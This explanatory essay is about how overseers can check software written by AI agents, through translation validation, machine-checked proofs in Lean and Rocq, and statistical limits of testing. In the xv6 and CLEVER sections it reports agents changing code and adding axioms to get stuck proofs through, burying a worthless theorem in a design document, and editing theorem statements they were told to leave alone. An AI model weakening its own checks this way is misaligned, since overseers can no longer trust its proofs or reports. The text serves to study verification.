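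The researchers inspected all 84 violations and traced most of them to one incorrect optimisation in LLVM. Raising the time limit from one minute to five increased the number of proofs by less than 5%, so more computing time would not have helped much with the unproved cases.

Alive2 also detected 29 of the 36 known LLVM bugs in a random sample. It missed one that appeared only after about 65,000 loop iterations, and five others because it assumed that calling a function never changes the caller's local variables.

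A solver's "no counterexample" result is only as reliable as the trusted base, the code and assumptions that must be correct for the check to be valid. Alive2's trusted base includes the solver Z3, in which the researchers found six bugs that could produce wrong answers. It also includes their definition of what each LLVM instruction means. LLVM's documentation was vague enough that different parts of the compiler handled one instruction differently, which had caused real miscompilations.

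### Proving that a port matches the original

When an agent ports a program to another language, the port can be checked against the old version. Most teams only test their ports, as the developers of Bun did. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) describes a system that compares C programs with their Rust ports on random inputs. The paper acknowledges that this is a weak check of equivalence.

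Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, set out to prove such ports correct. They had OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol translate 519 small C programs into Rust, then ran their tool, R2C2, on each translation:

1. An agent works out which data in the two programs correspond. For example, C may pass a list as an address and a length, while Rust passes both as a single value.
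2. The C and Rust compilers turn both programs into LLVM's intermediate language.
3. A second agent writes a proof that the Rust program refines the C program, using the proof assistant Rocq.
4. Rocq checks the proof, and R2C2 makes sure the agent has not added assumptions of its own.
5. If the agent decides that the translation is wrong, it must supply a counterexample, and R2C2 runs both programs to confirm it.

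Nobody has to trust the model that translated the program or the agent that wrote the proof.

These proofs cover loops of any length. One example finds duplicates in a list by sorting a copy and comparing neighbouring items. For this, the agent needs a statement that is true at the start of every round, which here is that both programs hold the same sorted list and are about to compare the same two items. It then proves that each round either ends both loops with the same answer or leaves the statement true for the next round.

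Kim and colleagues compared R2C2 with two earlier tools on the same translations. VERT tries random inputs, then checks what can happen within 14 iterations of each loop. The tool in *RustAssure* (2025) runs the original program and its translation on symbols instead of numbers and compares the resulting formulas.

| Tool | Found no difference | Reported a difference | Gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|
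| R2C2 | 486 (proved) | 26 | 7 |
| VERT | 158 | 132 | 229 |
| RustAssure | 147 | 74 | 298 |

VERT reported differences in 120 translations that R2C2 had proved correct, and all 120 were false alarms. In 65 of them, VERT had given the program an invalid input, such as a list with the wrong length. The comparison favours R2C2, because its developers used this benchmark to choose which library functions and data types to support.

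Only three of R2C2's 26 counterexamples revealed real errors. The other 23 were false alarms caused by undefined behaviour in the C programs. In one of the real errors, the C program stores the length of a string in a 32-bit integer. For a string of 4,294,967,299 characters, the stored length wraps round to 3, so the program reads three characters and continues running. The Rust version tries to read the whole string and crashes. Few testers would try a string that long. The other two errors appear only when the computer runs out of memory, and the researchers accept that some people would tolerate them.

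A success rate of 94% is impressive, but the programs averaged 13 lines and the longest had 154. R2C2 took an average of 23 minutes and $2.91 per program, or about 22 cents a line. At that rate, checking a port of 100,000 lines would cost about $22,000, slightly more than it cost to write CCC. The real cost would probably be higher, since checking a 312-line image compression library took nearly 20 hours, more than twice as long per line as the small programs.

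People still had to state which inputs each program should accept, such as lists that aren't empty. If they exclude too many, the proof won't cover some inputs that matter. R2C2 also relies on its descriptions of 49 Rust library functions, and nobody has proved that these descriptions match how the functions behave.

### When the original is wrong

*Heimdall* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to eBPF programs in real use. These are small extensions that run inside the Linux kernel to monitor or filter what a computer is doing. A model ports each one from C to Rust, and Z3 then searches for an input on which the two versions return different values, store different data or report different events. Of 115 ports, *Heimdall* proved 109 equivalent and three partly equivalent, while the other three were too large. About half of the programs came from a collection that averages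 175 lines. eBPF programs suit a solver better than most software does, because Linux refuses to load one unless it can establish that the program will finish.

The proofs assume that every call to the kernel's helper functions succeeds and that memory a program has not filled contains zeros. The researchers chose these assumptions so that a port could handle errors the C version ignored. But a bug in how the port handles a failed call could then go undetected by the proof.

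A counterexample can also mean that the port is right and the original is wrong. One C program, biostacks, was supposed to copy a 16-byte command name but used the size of the name's address, 8 bytes, so it cut long names short. The Rust port copied the whole name, so the two versions differed. Dasu and colleagues found nine bugs in the original programs, whose developers have fixed eight. Two of the nine revealed kernel addresses that Linux hides from attackers.

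Heimdall uses a model to decide which version is at fault, and a developer can review any bug the model reports in the C program. If the model wrongly identifies the port as faulty, it sends the port back for repair, which could reintroduce the C program's bug.

### When "the same behaviour" has no definite meaning

Sometimes the original program doesn't settle what a faithful port should do. The security company Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* gives this C function as an example:

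```c
int increment(int n) {
    return n + 1;
}
```

Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 all translated the C function into a Python function that returns `n + 1`. Python integers have no fixed maximum, so it returns 2,147,483,648 when `n` is 2,147,483,647. In C, that addition usually has undefined behavior.

Trail of Bits says the translation changes the function's meaning. Under the definition of refinement, however, it is correct, because C allows any result in this case. The article's broader point is still a good one, because the C code doesn't show what its programmer was relying on. The programmer may have known that `n` would never be that large, or may have seen that their compiler wraps the result round to a negative number and relied on this elsewhere. In the second case, the port would break the program even though a refinement proof would succeed.

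An overseer could instead compare the port with the compiled C program, which has a definite result, but the port would then have to copy whatever one compiler happened to do. Twenty of R2C2's false alarms arose in much this way, when the compiled C program wrapped round after an overflow and the Rust version behaved differently. Kim and colleagues reasonably call these false alarms because C allows any result after such an overflow, but a company whose customers depend on the old program might want to know about them.

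### Larger programs and new software

A proof of refinement requires a precise definition of what both programs mean. Kim and colleagues found no existing definitions of C and Rust that described behaviour in the same terms, so they compared the programs in LLVM's intermediate language. To check CCC's optimisations as Alive2 checks LLVM's, someone would first have to define CCC's own intermediate language precisely.

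Programs that interact with the outside world are harder to compare. R2C2 matches file operations one by one, so it can't prove a port correct if the original reads a file in several steps and the port reads it in one. Programs that do several things at once are harder still. If two threads each perform ten steps, the steps can occur in 184,756 orders, and a proof has to account for every order that could affect the result. Alive2, R2C2 and Heimdall treat the code they check as if it ran alone.

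Alive2 handles large programs by checking one function at a time. If every optimised function refines its original, so does the whole program. This works because the optimisations it checks keep each function separate. An agent porting a large program may merge functions, split them or reorganise the data they share, which may leave no matching pairs to compare. Asking the agent to keep the original structure would make the port easier to check but might also make the new code less natural and harder to maintain.

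Most importantly, translation validation needs an original program to compare the translation with. A validator could check CCC's translation of each program it compiles, because the user supplies the C code. It couldn't check CCC itself, because the agents wrote CCC from scratch. The same is true of any software that agents build from a request in ordinary language. To prove such software correct, somebody has to write a specification in logic.

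## Can a machine-checked proof replace reading the code?

Once somebody has written a specification in logic, agents can try to prove that their program meets it for every input. The proof may be much longer than the program, but nobody has to read it, because another program can check it.

### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is software for writing proofs that a computer can check. Rocq, which Kim and colleagues used to check ports from C to Rust, is one example, and Lean is another. Lean is also a programming language, so a program and the theorems about it can sit in the same file. This function adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n, and the theorem below it gives a formula for the result:

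```lean
def total : Nat → Nat
  | 0 => 0
  | n + 1 => total n + (n + 1)

theorem total_formula (n : Nat) :
    2 * total n = n * (n + 1)
```

A test might try n = 10 and find that both sides equal 110. A proof has to cover every n, which takes two steps:

1. When n is 0, both sides are 0.
2. Suppose the formula holds for some n. The next total is larger by n + 1, so twice that total is n(n + 1) + 2(n + 1), which equals (n + 1)(n + 2). The formula therefore holds for the next number too.

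Lean breaks a proof like this into very small steps. A part of Lean called the kernel then checks that each step follows from a fixed set of rules. De Moura puts the size of such a kernel at a few thousand lines, small enough for people to audit completely. The check is the same whether a person or a model wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that a model can "hallucinate nonsense" without doing harm, because the checker will reject it.

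The trusted base is therefore the kernel, the axioms (statements the proof assumes without proving) and the theorem. People have written independent versions of Lean's kernel, so a second kernel can check the first one's result. A command lists the axioms a proof uses. But someone still has to read the theorem and the definitions it depends on. If `total` contained a mistake, the kernel could still accept a proof about the faulty function.

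Translation validation needs a new proof each time a compiler runs, whereas a proof about the compiler itself covers every compilation until someone changes the compiler.

### Thirteen million lines of proof

The largest Lean proof so far is mathematical. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In 1995, Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which was 129 pages long and took mathematicians months to check.

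In September 2026, Anthropic published a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days. It contains 13 million lines and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. People occasionally told the agents what to work on first but, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, wrote no mathematics, and no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal.

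While the agents worked, a platform called Prove2Me checked each theorem separately and assumed that the theorems it relied on were true. Two false theorems could pass this check by relying on each other, so the team recompiled the whole proof as a single project. The build fails if the final theorem depends on any axiom other than Lean's three standard ones, or if any proof contains `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

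Two outside tools then checked the result. One, comparator, confirmed that the theorem matched a reference statement that used only Mathlib, the Lean community's mathematical library, and ran the entire proof through the kernel again. The other, nanoda, a separate version of the kernel written in Rust, accepted every step. The build also derives Mathlib's own statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from the one the agents proved.

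The agents made mistakes. On the last day, one approved a false intermediate theorem, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only reasoned about. Such mistakes slowed the work, but they couldn't make the final result false, because a false theorem has no valid proof.

The text is also poor by the usual standards. In an assessment that Anthropic published, Claude called it "not readable as mathematics" and found that about a fifth of the lines in the proof files were copies of material elsewhere in the project. Moving to a newer version of Lean meant changing 26% of those files. A full build takes almost six hours on 96 processor cores. The duplication makes the proof harder to maintain but doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, whereas this much duplication in a product would be a serious problem because someone might fix a bug in one copy and miss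 the others.

This is strong evidence that people can rely on a very long proof without reading it. But Fermat's Last Theorem is unusually easy to state. It involves only whole numbers, addition and powers, so anyone who knows some algebra can see that the Lean version has the right meaning. The agents also had to define many advanced concepts, but a bad definition could not have weakened the final theorem, because its statement doesn't use them. A theorem about software, by contrast, usually has to describe the software, its inputs and often the machine it runs on.

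### A false proof of the same theorem

Soon afterwards, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presented a proof only a few lines long that exploited a bug in Lean, and Lean's editor marked it as correct.

Lean can establish the result of a calculation in two ways. Normally the kernel works through the definitions. A faster option, `native_decide`, compiles the calculation, runs it as machine code and accepts the answer. The bug was in a function that extracts part of a text. When someone asked for one byte at an enormously high position, past the end of the text, the compiled code returned the whole text instead of the empty text that the function's definition gave.

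A user could therefore use the first method to prove that the result was empty, and the second to prove that it was "a truly marvelous proof". These statements contradict each other, and a contradiction lets a user prove anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

Using `native_decide` adds an axiom that the compiled answer is right, so trusting the proof also means trusting Lean's compiler. The kernel was not at fault. Trail of Bits listed the axioms behind the false proof and found this one in addition to the three standard ones. Claude's proof uses only the standard three, so it can't have relied on the bug. Lean's developers fixed the fault completely within five days. An overseer who looked only at the tick marks in the editor would have accepted the false proof, but listing its axioms would have given them good reason to reject it.

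### A compression program with a proof

Agents have also written software and proved theorems about it. One example is lean-zip, a version in Lean of the widely used compression library zlib. De Moura reports that Claude built it with little human guidance in an experiment run by his colleague Kim Morrison. The program passed zlib's existing tests, and Claude then proved that compressing data and decompressing it returns the original:

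decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

This holds at every compression level for any data smaller than one gigabyte, a limit unrelated to compression. De Moura explains that the agent chose a limit large enough to complete its proof, and he expects a human engineer would have removed it.

The round-trip theorem is only a partial specification, since functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy it. The zlib tests rule out those functions, and other theorems cover parts of the compression format, but the round-trip theorem alone does not show that lean-zip is a correct version of zlib.

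*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it. The article's author removed the theorems and the documentation, so that the Claude agent doing the testing wouldn't know that the code had proofs and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, and they executed the program 105,823,818 times. They found no memory faults in the code that the proofs cover, but they did find two bugs outside it:

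- **Lean's runtime**, the C++ code that supports every running Lean program, could write past the end of a block of memory. To store n bytes, it reserved n + 24. If n was the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped round to 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and then tried to read a vastly larger amount into them.
- **The archive reader**, the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP files, believed whatever size a file claimed for its contents. A 156-byte file that claimed to hold several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

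Neither bug contradicts a theorem. The runtime is part of the trusted base, because the proof is about Lean's definitions and applies to the running program only if the runtime executes them correctly. No theorem covered the archive reader, even though it handles files from untrusted sources.

Even after 105 million runs, the clean result for the rest of the code is stronger evidence about Lean as a programming language than about lean-zip's proofs. The tools looked for crashes and misuse of memory, whereas the round-trip theorem is about correct output. Lean also prevents most memory errors in ordinary programs without theorems.

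### A compiler with a proof

The tests that Yang and colleagues ran in 2011 on CompCert, the C compiler with a machine-checked proof, are better evidence, because Csmith looks for wrong output. If B(P) again means all the behaviours that a program P may show, CompCert's central theorem is roughly this:

for every C program S, if the compiler turns S into T, then B(T) ⊆ B(S)

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* notes that Csmith found bugs in the unproved part of CompCert but none in its proved optimisation passes. In GCC, by contrast, most of the bugs that Yang and colleagues could trace to a particular stage were in the one that does most of the optimising.

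An overseer might want the same theorem for CCC, though de Moura noted soon after CCC's release that nobody was trying to prove it correct. The theorem fits on one line, but it relies on precise definitions of how every C program and every processor instruction behaves. Even with those definitions, a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem. So would one that accepted a "break" statement outside a loop, as CCC does, because the theorem doesn't require a compiler to reject invalid programs.

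### When the theorem is as long as the program

Kaashoek and Zeldovich's *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) gives the best picture so far of what such a theorem involves for a whole system. They used Claude Code to prove properties of xv6, a small teaching operating system whose kernel is 6,657 lines of C and assembly written by people. The proof takes 1.6 million lines of Rocq, including about 330,000 that other tools generated. The proof is about the bytes of the compiled kernel, so nobody has to trust the C compiler.

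The main theorem describes what may appear on the screen. If a user types `echo hello world`, the system may print only `hello world` or one of a few listed error messages. The theorem also covers several other commands and allows for a power cut at any moment. To satisfy it, the kernel has to manage memory, files and several processor cores correctly.

The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and its programs. For example, the search program `grep` silently stopped reading when it reached a line of 1,023 or more bytes. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also found a bug in the official processor model, which had been part of their trusted base.

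They didn't read the proofs. They did count how many lines of definitions give the main theorem its meaning:

| What the definitions describe | Lines |
|---|---|
| The processor | 21,212 |
| Shared memory and the rest of the machine | 1,202 |
| Devices such as the disk | 1,797 |
| The initial contents of the disk | 37 |
| What the screen may show | 1,591 |
| Total | 25,839 |

At 200 lines an hour, reading all of this would take 129 hours, compared with 33 for the kernel. The comparison is a little unfair, because the processor model comes from the organisation that maintains the RISC-V standard, and other projects can share the work of checking it. Excluding the model, the other 4,627 lines would take 23 hours. Reading the kernel would also miss many of its bugs, whereas a valid proof rules out every fault that the theorem covers. Proof did not save much reading here, but it might save more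 on a larger system if the code grew faster than the description of what it should do.

Someone has to read the definitions. Late in the project, an agent disclosed that its theorem about crashes was worthless, because the theorem assumed that the computer always restarted with a fresh copy of the original disk. The agent had recorded this in a long design document that the researchers hadn't read in full. Another agent got stuck on a proof because of a bug in the kernel it was verifying. It failed to spot the bug, changed the kernel's code and added an axiom to get past the problem. Listing the axioms would expose the added one, but a proof assistant accepts a theorem even if an assumption makes it worthless.

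The finished theorem restricts what the system may print but doesn't require it to print anything, so a computer that did nothing would satisfy it. The researchers ruled this out by running xv6 and typing a command. The theorem also leaves open whether one program can spy on another's data.

Pnueli and colleagues objected that changing a compiler means redoing its proof. The same is true of a kernel, but agents make this less of a problem. Each time the researchers changed and recompiled xv6, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours.

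The whole xv6 project took 102 days. According to Kleppmann, an earlier proof of the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C, or about half a person-day per line. Even if both xv6 researchers worked every day, they spent about 0.03 person-days per line, roughly a sixteenth as much. This ratio is only a rough guide because it leaves out the cost of running the agents and the two projects proved different theorems.

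### How often do agents succeed?

Agents are now good at proving small programs correct. CLEVER is a collection of 161 short programming problems in Lean that require an agent to write a formal specification, a program and a proof from an English description. In the original 2025 evaluation, the best systems completed one problem.

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested newer agents on the same problems with more time. It found that 80 of CLEVER's reference specifications were wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of these findings. On the 78 problems with usable references, GPT-5.4 wrote and proved a correct program for 72, or 92.3%. When agents wrote their own specifications, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 151 of 157 problems, or 96.2%, over two runs. The 96.2% figure depends partly on the agents' own judgment of whether their specifications were valid, although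 the researchers inspected Claude's. A typical proof attempt with Opus 4.6 cost $1.17, and attempts that ran for the full hour without finishing cost about $11.

Larger tasks are harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 Lean projects, each with several connected modules. Agents had 90 minutes per project to write the program and prove that it met its specifications. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications but finished only 27 projects. *Vero* counts only finished projects as successes, because a program may violate any specification left unproved. Every agent failed to finish the same ten projects. Many of the difficult specifications described a property of the whole project, so the agent first had to find facts that stayed true throughout it. The projects were still small compared with what agent teams build. The best agent wrote a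 median of 65 lines of program and more than 1,000 lines of proof.

Both studies used models that their makers have since replaced, so success rates are probably higher now. The same caution applies to *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, in which Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) translated parts of real cryptographic software from Rust into Lean and proved properties of eight components. They stated six theorems for one function. An AI prover completed two in February, and the other four were still unproved in May. People had to design the specifications and work out what stays true on each pass through a loop.

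Klaus and colleagues sometimes rewrote a Rust function in a simpler form and verified that version instead, because their translation tools couldn't handle some of the original code. The proof then applies to the real software only if the two versions match, which adds another assumption to the trusted base.

Agents can also change a program to make it easier to prove correct. In five cases, Ye and colleagues saw agents replace an algorithm that was hard to prove with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specifications. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in a Lean program that decompresses files. Several models could prove detailed properties of one of its tables in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of the monthly allowance on a $20 subscription, but they had to change the code that built the table. The finished program was ten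 times slower than the standard one, and attempts to use fast assembly code with a proof worked only for tiny functions.

### Is it the right theorem?

De Moura argues that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, proof should become the normal way to establish that software works. A system can learn to satisfy any fixed set of tests, but a proof covers every input and "cannot be gamed". He also argues that components with proofs are safer to combine, because each can rely on what the others guarantee. Kleppmann expects that people will eventually have no more reason to read AI-written code than they now have to read the machine code a compiler produces.

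De Moura is right about a proof of a fixed theorem, but agents do try to change the theorem. In early runs by Sosso and colleagues, the model Kimi K2.5 often edited parts of the file it was supposed to leave alone, for instance by adding an assumption to the theorem it had to prove. This is easier to catch than an agent gaming its tests, because a program can compare the theorem with the original and list the axioms the proof uses, as comparator did for the Fermat proof.

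It's much harder to catch a theorem that was wrong from the start. One of CLEVER's faulty specifications used "or" where it needed "and", which cancelled the requirement to return the longest item. Fifteen others confused "if" with "and". Suppose a function must return a list of n items if n is positive. If the specification instead requires n to be positive *and* the list to have n items, no program can meet it when n is −1. Experts had written these short specifications by hand for beginners' exercises.

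De Moura expects such mistakes to surface during proof writing, because an agent will get stuck trying to prove something false. The CLEVER results support this only in part. Claude reported the fault while attempting the proof in 44 of the 81 problems with a faulty specification or supporting definition. In 34 others, it wrote a program that satisfied the faulty specification, and Lean accepted the proof. A mistake that makes a specification too weak is especially likely to go unnoticed, because it makes the proof easier. Comparing two independently written specifications exposed far more of the faults.

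Kleppmann accepts that specifications can be wrong, but points out that writing one is much easier than writing a proof. That difference matters less now that agents write the proofs. An overseer needs to know whether the specification is easier to check than the code, and for xv6 it was not clearly easier.

De Moura's best answer is to use a simple, slow program as the specification. For a route finder, someone could write a short program that tries every possible route and keeps the shortest. Agents could then write a fast version and prove that it always gives the same answer. The overseer would read only the slow version. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) applies the same idea to existing programs, with agents that search for a faster version and prove it equivalent to the original.

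This works well for compression, encryption and other tasks that are short to describe but need complicated code to run fast. It helps much less with a product like the million-line one at OpenAI, where most of the code exists because users asked for many separate features, and a simpler program with the same behaviour might not be much shorter. There, an overseer could ask the agents to prove a few important, easily stated properties, such as that no customer can open another customer's files, but would still have to rely on testing for the rest.

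## How much confidence does a clean test run justify?

When agents have proved only a few properties of a program, the overseer has to rely on tests for the rest, and eventually the tests stop failing. Regehr's repaired copy of CCC compiled about 200,000 random Csmith programs without a miscompilation. That result puts an upper bound on how often the compiler is likely to miscompile programs of that kind, but it can't prove that the compiler never miscompiles anything.

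### The rule of three

Suppose a program fails on a share q of all inputs, and a tester draws n inputs at random. Each input passes with probability 1 − q, so all n pass with probability

(1 − q)ⁿ

If q is large, a clean run would take remarkable luck. Statisticians usually rule out any q that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest q they can't rule out makes this probability exactly 0.05, which gives

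q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. After 10 clean tests, the exact bound is 26% and the approximate one 30%. After 100 tests, they are 2.95% and 3%.

For 200,000 clean runs, the bound is 1.5 failures per 100,000 programs. That is far below CCC's failure rate before the repairs, but CCC may still fail much more often than a mature compiler. The newest LLVM release that Yang and colleagues tested failed on about 0.2 programs per 100,000. A compiler with seven times that failure rate would have a 6% chance of no failures in 200,000 programs.

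The "95%" means that if overseers always calculated their bounds this way, at least 95% of the bounds would be above the true failure rate. To say that there is a 95% chance that this particular compiler's failure rate is below the bound, overseers also need an assumption about how good the compiler was likely to be before anyone tested it. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) shows that the two approaches require almost the same number of tests if the assumption is that every failure rate is equally likely. For 99% confidence that a system fails at most once in 1,000 uses, the standard method requires 4,603 clean tests, and the method with that assumption requires 4,602.

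The conditions matter more, and *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) lists the main ones. The mix of test inputs must match the mix in real use, the tests must be independent of one another, and the tester must notice every failure. For CCC, the bound therefore applies only to programs generated the way Csmith generates them, and only to errors that change the checksum. It sets no limit on failures in programs that use parts of C Csmith can't generate, and Regehr has no doubt that more bugs remain there.

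### Testing until it passes

A clean run is weaker evidence if it follows a series of failures and repairs. Littlewood and Wright studied this problem after one of them took part in discussions about software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The operator had agreed to run about 5,000 simulated emergencies without a failure. The question was what to require if the software failed in one of them and engineers fixed the fault.

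Repeating the same test after a failure is too lenient. A system that fails once in 1,000 emergencies has a 1% chance of handling 4,603 in a row. If the engineers could keep restarting the test, the system would eventually pass, even if they never fixed anything.

Littlewood and Wright instead count every test and every failure since the beginning, as if the repairs had made no difference. With one failure, the system needs 6,635 tests in total, and with nine it needs 18,778. If the first failure comes on the 1,000th test, the engineers must follow it with 5,635 clean ones, about a thousand more than the original target. A failure near the end of the original run requires fewer further tests, because the clean tests before it still count.

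The final YARPGen run on CCC followed 11 repairs. If each counts as one failure under this rule, the 95% bound rises from 1.5 to about 9 per 100,000. This is probably too harsh, since most of the repairs seem to have worked, but it allows for Regehr having kept testing and repairing until a run came back clean.

The Csmith run needs less correction, because Codex had not used any Csmith failures to guide its repairs. It was also the first Csmith run that Regehr reports on the repaired compiler, so he did not pick the last and best of several attempts. If Csmith had found more bugs and Codex had fixed them until the failures stopped, the final Csmith run would have had the same weakness as the YARPGen run.

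Littlewood and Wright's rule also leaves out the possibility that a repair introduces a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time afterwards. That is hard to do while agents keep changing the software. CCC's agents finished a session about every ten minutes, and each change they merged meant that the earlier clean runs had tested a slightly different program. An overseer who wants to use the rule of three has to stop the agents and test one fixed version.

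### Why testing can't show very high reliability

Some software has to be far more reliable than a compiler. Littlewood and Strigini say civil airliners are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure condition in 10⁹ hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate takes 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut that to 34 years, as long as nobody changed the software in the meantime.

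Even when a program improves quickly as engineers remove bugs, showing that it is extremely reliable can still take impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, extended the trend in data from an earlier experiment. In one program, removing the first six bugs cut the failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. If that trend continued, the program would reach a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight after 23 bugs were removed. However, the 23rd bug would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years of running, by coincidence the same figure as before.

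Testing finds the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining ones take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose estimated average time between failures rose from 289 units of running time at the 40th failure to 1,054 at the 130th. Over the same period, total testing time rose from 22 times the current average to 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running.

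Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive few inputs and can be tested much faster than they run in use. If a system gets one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time for their ten-hour target falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. Compilers can benefit in a similar way, because a tester can run as many copies as there are machines. At the pace of Regehr's overnight run, showing that CCC fails on fewer than one Csmith program in a billion would take 15,000 nights, or 15 nights with a thousand times the hardware. Flight control software doesn't have this advantage, because it handles ten or more inputs a second, and Butler and Finelli note that such systems usually need most of their computer's speed to keep up.

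An overseer could also rely on evidence from outside the tests. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000. Someone who believes after such a short test that the program will probably run for a million hours must have more or less believed it before the test.

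A good record might justify such a belief, but records are short. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nobody had any prior view of it, the expected probability of success next time is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

If an agent team had delivered eight sound systems in a row, there would be a 90% chance that its ninth would be sound too, assuming that the new project resembles the old ones and the method hasn't changed. Replacing the team's model with a newer one would arguably restart the count, even if the newer model is better.

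### Estimating what the tests haven't reached

The rule of three uses only the number of tests and the fact that none failed. Testers usually know more, because they can record which parts of the program each input exercised. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed a method from ecologists, who face a similar problem when they estimate how many species in a forest they haven't yet seen.

Suppose ten inputs take four different paths through a program. Path A occurs five times, B three times, and C and D once each. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input takes a new path is the number of paths seen exactly once, f₁, divided by the number of inputs:

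f₁ / n = 2 / 10 = 20%

This is reasonable because, if we set aside one of the ten inputs at random, there is a two in ten chance that its path is C or D and so does not appear among the other nine.

Böhme ran AFL, a widely used fuzzer, on libjpeg-turbo, a library for reading images:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
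| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 1 in 142,000 | 1 in 1.3 million |

The fuzzer, AFL, had found no crashes after 24 hours. Böhme counts a crash as a new kind of behaviour, so the chance of finding one with the next input can't be higher than the chance of finding anything new. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance of finding anything new is therefore a loose upper limit on the chance of finding a crash. If AFL's inputs were independent random draws, the rule of three would put the crash rate below 1 in 40 million. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful for deciding whether to continue, since it shows how quickly the fuzzer is still reaching new behaviour.

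A related formula estimates how many paths the fuzzer could ever reach. It adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number already found, where f₂ is the number of paths seen exactly twice. For libjpeg-turbo, this gives about 6,370 paths after 12 hours and 5,200 after 24. AFL found 5,392 in a week, so the 24-hour estimate was too low and made the program look more thoroughly explored than it was.

AFL builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code, so its chance of finding a particular bug can rise as it runs, which may explain the shortfall. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for purely random testing substantially underestimate the risk that remains after testing with fuzzers like AFL. A tester who relied on them might stop orders of magnitude too early. Csmith doesn't adjust its programs to what the compiler does, so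 the simple estimate suits it better.

The estimate can also be much too high when testers count lines or blocks of code instead of whole paths, as they often do, because one input can reach many blocks for the first time. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the 100th input enters a long, rarely used part of a program. The number of blocks seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimated probability of finding something new becomes 10.21, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. The paper instead counts the inputs that reached at least one block that no other input reached. Only three did, so the estimate is 3%. On real programs, a tester who used the older estimate to decide when to stop would waste about seven times as much testing time as one who used the new estimate.

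These estimates apply only to inputs the fuzzer can produce. A different fuzzer may still find many bugs, as other methods did in GCC and LLVM after Csmith had stopped finding them. Groce and Regehr say this is partly because a few bugs cause most of the failures, so once those are fixed, the first fuzzer very rarely triggers the ones that remain.

Running the same fuzzer for longer is an expensive way to find more bugs. Böhme and Falk found in *Fuzzing* that finding each additional bug in the same amount of time requires multiplying the number of machines. If finding one more bug a day takes twice as many machines, finding ten more a day takes about a thousand times as many. Switching to a fuzzer that generates inputs differently is usually a better use of the money.

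### How strong are the checks?

A clean run justifies little confidence if the tests would also have passed on a faulty program. The usual measure of a test suite's strength is code coverage, the share of a program's code that runs during testing. Mutation testing measures that strength more directly. A tool plants a small fault in the program and runs the tests, then repeats this with many other faults and counts how many the tests detect.

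For example, a one-line leap-year function might be:

```c
return y % 4 == 0 && (y % 100 != 0 || y % 400 == 0);
```

Any test runs the only line, so line coverage is 100% from the first test onwards. Planting three faults separates weak tests from strong ones:

| Planted fault | Tests for 2023 and 2024 | Adding 1900 and 2000 | Adding 1600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 becomes 5 | Detected | Detected | Detected |
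| 100 becomes 200 | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| 400 becomes 500 | Missed | Missed | Detected |

The third fault survives four sensible tests because 2000 is divisible by both 400 and 500. A planted fault that survives also helps the tester identify a missing test.

Tests can't detect faults in code they never run, so low coverage is a clear warning, but high coverage is much weaker evidence that tests will detect real faults. Csmith, for example, exposed dozens of bugs in GCC while barely raising coverage of GCC's code.

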